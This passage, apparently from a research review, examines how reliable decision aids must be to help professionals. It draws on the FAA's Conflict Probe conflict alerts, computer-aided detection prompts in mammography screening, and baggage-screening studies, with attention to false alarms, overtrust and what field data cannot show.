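Conflict Probe, an FAA tool, uses each aircraft's speed, heading and flight plan to predict conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. Its measured reliability depended on how many uneventful cases were counted. The tool showed its predictions on a planning screen beside the main radar screen. A controller working alone in heavy traffic hardly looks at the planning screen, so the FAA considered putting the alerts on the radar screen, but controllers generally thought the tool gave too many false alarms for that.

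FAA engineers had already tested changes to the software on recorded traffic from Washington and Chicago. Recordings contain few conflicts because controllers resolve most of them in advance, so the engineers shifted flight times to create more. In the Washington test they counted every pair of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other, although only pairs within 5 miles and 1,000 feet were conflicts. If two aircraft passed 24 miles apart and the tool gave no alert, the engineers scored a correct rejection, even though no controller would have worried about that pair.

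Rein and colleagues therefore calculated the reliability twice, first with all the correct rejections and then with none. The table shows the best results for each version of the software.

| Traffic and software | All correct rejections counted | None counted | Share of alerts that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, before the changes | 91.8% | 10.4% | 10.5% |
| Washington, after the changes | 96.4% | 19.2% | 19.8% |
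| Chicago, before the changes | 87.6% | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Chicago, after the changes | 94.8% | 24.4% | 24.5% |

They compared these figures with the 65% crossover from their pooled analysis (interval 39% to 72%). The tool was above the whole interval by one count and below it by the other. On the Washington figures, its reliability would be 65% if the count included about 1.3 correct rejections for every hit, miss or false alarm. The engineers' boundaries gave about 21. Leaving out up to roughly 94% of the pairs that the tool rightly ignored would therefore have kept its reliability at or above 65%. Which pairs to count was a question for controllers.

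The threshold has the same problem, because the reliability figures in some of the pooled studies included no correct rejections, while in others correct rejections made up as much as 95% of cases. The 67% and 75% figures for the aids used by certified controllers appear to exclude them. Without correct rejections, Conflict Probe scored between 19% and 24%, far below any aid in the pooled set.

Rein and colleagues concluded that the FAA needed a criterion specific to air traffic control, and that an aid should get credit for staying silent only when the silence is useful to the controller. They pointed out that only one of their 12 studies involved air traffic control. They also thought that even an aid that is 80% or 90% reliable could harm experienced controllers. The certified controllers in that one study benefited from an aid that was 75% reliable, so the concern is reasonable but little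 evidence supports it.

The FAA then tried to find the criterion by experiment. In *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016) had eight certified controllers each work a busy sector alone in 12 sessions of 50 minutes. They meant to vary the reliability of Conflict Probe's alerts, but an error in setting up the simulation kept the settings the same throughout, so the experiment couldn't show how reliable the alerts had to be.

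It did show how controllers responded to a version less reliable than the one in service. When the alerts appeared only on the planning screen, controllers didn't use them. When the alerts also appeared on the radar screen, controllers took less than half as long to correct a poorly chosen altitude instruction, and their workload didn't change. But observers saw that when the improved software put its alerts on the radar screen, controllers were slightly less aware of the traffic and tended to wait for alerts instead of searching for conflicts.

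Because controllers ignored the planning screen, comparing the two arrangements is close to comparing an aid with no aid. The comparison suggests that experts with a heavy workload can gain from an aid even when most of its predictions are false. However, the improved software showed only its most serious alerts on the radar screen, and most of the false alerts were milder, so controllers saw a better aid than its overall reliability implies. The older software also put the milder alerts on the radar screen, and controllers found them distracting. Traffic rose and fell within every session, so the averages combine light and heavy periods.

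Controllers wanted some of the alerts that were counted as false. One controller saw two aircraft on course to pass about 6 miles apart and wondered why there was no alert. Others asked for warnings at distances between 5.5 and 8 miles. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) similarly distinguishes alerts that have no justification from nuisance alerts, which are correct according to the system's settings. An engineer who scores both kinds as errors will underestimate how useful an aid is to controllers who want early warning, but scoring neither as an error overlooks the distraction.

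### Computer prompts in mammography

Radiologists who read screening mammograms decide whether to recall each woman for more tests. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas with prompts, and the reader then judges whether they are cancer. In a British trial of one such tool, 50 experienced readers each read 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with prompts and once without. On average, prompts did not significantly change the share of cancers that readers recalled or the share of healthy women they did not recall.

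Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, reanalysed the trial to find out why. Without prompts, readers missed the cancer in 741 of 2,994 decisions (25%). The tool had correctly marked the cancer in 314 of these cases. If readers had recalled those women and changed no other decisions, they would have missed 14%. But they often dismissed correct prompts because they couldn't tell them from the many false ones.

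The table shows the decisions about cancers that changed between the two readings.

| What the tool did | Reader right only with prompts | Reader right only without prompts | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 147 | 113 | +34 |
| Failed to mark it | 73 | 89 | −16 |

The net gain was 18 correct decisions out of about 3,000, or 0.6 percentage points, so an average hides both the benefit of good prompts and the harm of bad ones. Many of the changes had nothing to do with the tool, because people don't always reach the same decision when they read a case twice, which is presumably why readers lost 113 cancers that the tool had marked. Changes for the better were still more common when the tool was right than when it was wrong (p = 0.03). The test assumes that decisions are independent, but the same readers and cancers appear many times, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value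 suggests.

### Hard cancers and unhelpful prompts

Alberdi and colleagues measured a case's difficulty by the share of readers who got it wrong. Prompts tended to reduce errors on cancers that fewer than about 60% of readers missed, and to increase errors on cancers that more than 60% missed. This contradicts the claim that aids help most on hard cases.

Cases that look very hard in one reading tend to look less hard in another. This effect does not explain why readers did worse with prompts on the hardest cancers, because it would make prompts seem to help there. It could account for part of the benefit on cancers of middling difficulty. The cancers classed as easier in the analysis include some that half of the readers missed, so prompts did help on fairly hard cases.

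The most likely explanation is that the tool failed on the same cancers as the readers. Readers made more errors on the cases that the tool got wrong, even when they worked without prompts. Unlike the aid given to the students who sorted shapes, the radiologists' aid was least reliable where they most needed help. In theory, this can remove the benefit on hard cases.

A prompt can direct a reader to a faint mark she has overlooked. It adds little if she has already seen the mark and thinks it is harmless, unless she takes the prompt as a second opinion. The tool's designers intended it only to draw attention, but some readers used it as a second opinion anyway. One said that, because of a prompt, she would probably recall a woman she would otherwise not have recalled.

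Readers also took the absence of prompts as a sign that a case was normal. This was partly justified, because most mammograms had at least one prompt, so having none was more informative than having one. When the tool correctly left a healthy woman's mammogram unmarked, readers recalled her 6 percentage points less often than they did without the tool. But when the tool misses a cancer, the same habit can lead readers to miss it too.

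Alberdi and colleagues tested this with a new set of 60 cases that included 30 cancers, 20 of which the tool had missed. Twenty readers from the original trial read the cases with prompts, and 19 other readers with similar experience read them without. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram, so the researchers excluded them. Readers with prompts recalled 61% of the remaining cancers and readers without prompts recalled 73%, a statistically significant difference.

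This is the clearest case of professionals doing worse with a weak aid. The tool was below break-even for finding these cancers, marking at most 10 of the 24 that counted. However, the readers had learned to use it on cases where it did much better, and the researchers made the new set look like a continuation of the trial. Readers who knew that the tool would miss most of the cancers would presumably have ignored the absence of a mark. The result is better evidence about an aid that gets worse without its users noticing than about one they know is weak.

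Overtrust is one explanation for the harm, but not the only one. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, point out that readers who did worse with prompts could also distrust the tool. They found that prompts reduced errors for some readers on some cases and increased them for others, and suggested several ways in which an aid can lead to missed cancers:

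- A reader who has to explain many false prompts may run out of time or concentration and search the rest of the image less thoroughly.
- A reader may reverse a decision to recall because the tool has marked nothing.
- A reader who knows that prompts are coming may put off a decision about a doubtful mark, and then let it go if no prompt appears.

Only the first of these depends directly on workload, and it can do harm even when the tool has marked the cancer correctly. A radiologist with a long list of cases has less time to examine false prompts, so a rule that works in an unhurried trial may fail in a busy clinic. The trial didn't test this because it didn't vary how many cases readers had to read.

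*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) argues, much as Lehner and colleagues do about shared errors, that a tool that is especially good at finding the cancers readers tend to miss could be very useful even if it is much worse at finding the others. However, readers in the trial complained that the tool missed obvious features, and such mistakes can make users lose trust in an aid.

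The net effect also depends on the mix of cases. If prompts lowered readers' miss rate for easier cancers by 2 percentage points and raised it for harder ones by 5, the two effects would cancel when 29% of the cancers were hard. The overall miss rate would fall by 1.3 points if 10% were hard and rise by 0.8 points if 40% were. A trial that includes extra hard cancers could therefore lead evaluators to reject a tool that would help in a clinic.

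The US regulator approved the tool in 1998, and newer AI systems may fail on different cancers. Their accuracy on the cases that radiologists find hard matters more than their average accuracy. The 2026 osteoporosis test with 12 physicians scored only how quickly they made correct diagnoses, so it provides no evidence on this.

### Baggage screening with volunteers

Baggage screening resembles mammography in that a person searches a cluttered X-ray image for something rare. The evidence is thinner, and much of it comes from people who aren't screeners. The one baggage study in Rein and colleagues' list, by Wiegmann and colleagues in 2006, had such volunteers search simulated luggage as their only task. With an aid that was right 78% of the time, they did better on three measures than they did without it, by 0.61, 1.23 and 2.46 standard deviations. The two larger gains were significant.

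Those are big gains for an aid not far above the usual 70%. They fit the idea that weak aids help on hard searches, because people who aren't trained screeners probably miss a lot. They don't show how much a trained screener would gain. The list has only one level of reliability for this task, so the result doesn't show where the break-even point is. The 2021 experiment in which people searched bags for knives has the same limitation, because it tested only an aid that was right 93% of the time.

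Real threats are rare, and this matters more than these experiments can show. The 78% aid caught 90% of the targets and gave a false alarm on 25% of harmless bags. Of its alerts, 47% were correct, which implies that about a fifth of the bags contained a target. The table shows how the same aid would perform if targets were rarer.

| Share of bags with a target | Reliability | Share of alerts that are right |
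|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78% | 47% |
| 1% | 75% | 3.5% |

The reliability hardly changes, but only about one alert in 28 is now real. Threats at a real airport are surely rarer than one bag in a hundred. People are less likely to act on an alert without checking it when fewer alerts are right, as Schuler's pooled slopes showed. A screener might therefore ignore an aid that volunteers found very helpful, or spend much of her day opening harmless bags. An experiment with many targets can't reveal either problem.

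### What field data can't show

Field data on professionals at work rarely allow a fair comparison of aids with different reliability. Airports and hospitals don't normally assign some staff to a 65% reliable aid and others to an 85% reliable one. They buy one tool and replace it when a better one comes out, and by then the staff, cases and procedures may have changed too.

Users also decide when to consult an aid. Controllers in the Conflict Probe simulation ignored the planning screen when working alone in heavy traffic. If researchers compared controllers' performance when they did and didn't look at the screen, they would mostly be comparing quiet periods with busy ones, and the aid might seem to help even if it did nothing.

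Serious cases are rare in practice. Fewer than 1% of women who attend breast screening have cancer, whereas a third of the cases in the British trial were cancers. By the usual sample-size formula, a health service would need about 240 cancers with the aid and 240 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 73% to 61% in the share of cancers recalled, the size of the fall in the follow-up experiments. That means screening at least 24,000 women in each group. Detecting an effect of 0.6 points, like the average in the trial, would take millions of women.

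In the field it is also hard to know whether an aid was right. A controller who gets an alert will usually turn one of the aircraft, and then nobody can tell whether they would have come too close. To judge the alerts in their simulation, Willems and colleagues had to develop a method of replaying the traffic up to each alert and letting it run on without the controller's later instructions, which can't be done with real traffic. Accidents present the same problem. According to *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), investigators have partly blamed the cry-wolf effect for some aircraft collisions. But nobody can tell from an accident how many others the same alerts prevented.

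Trials with rare events added are more informative about an aid's effect, but they leave out conditions that affect it in practice. Radiologists in the British screening programme usually have a colleague read the same case, and can look at earlier mammograms. They also have months to learn what a tool tends to miss. Readers observed over about a month formed expectations of which features the tool would mark, and some used them to dismiss prompts. This experience could lower the break-even point by helping readers recognise bad advice, or raise it if they come to expect that the tool has missed nothing when it marks nothing.
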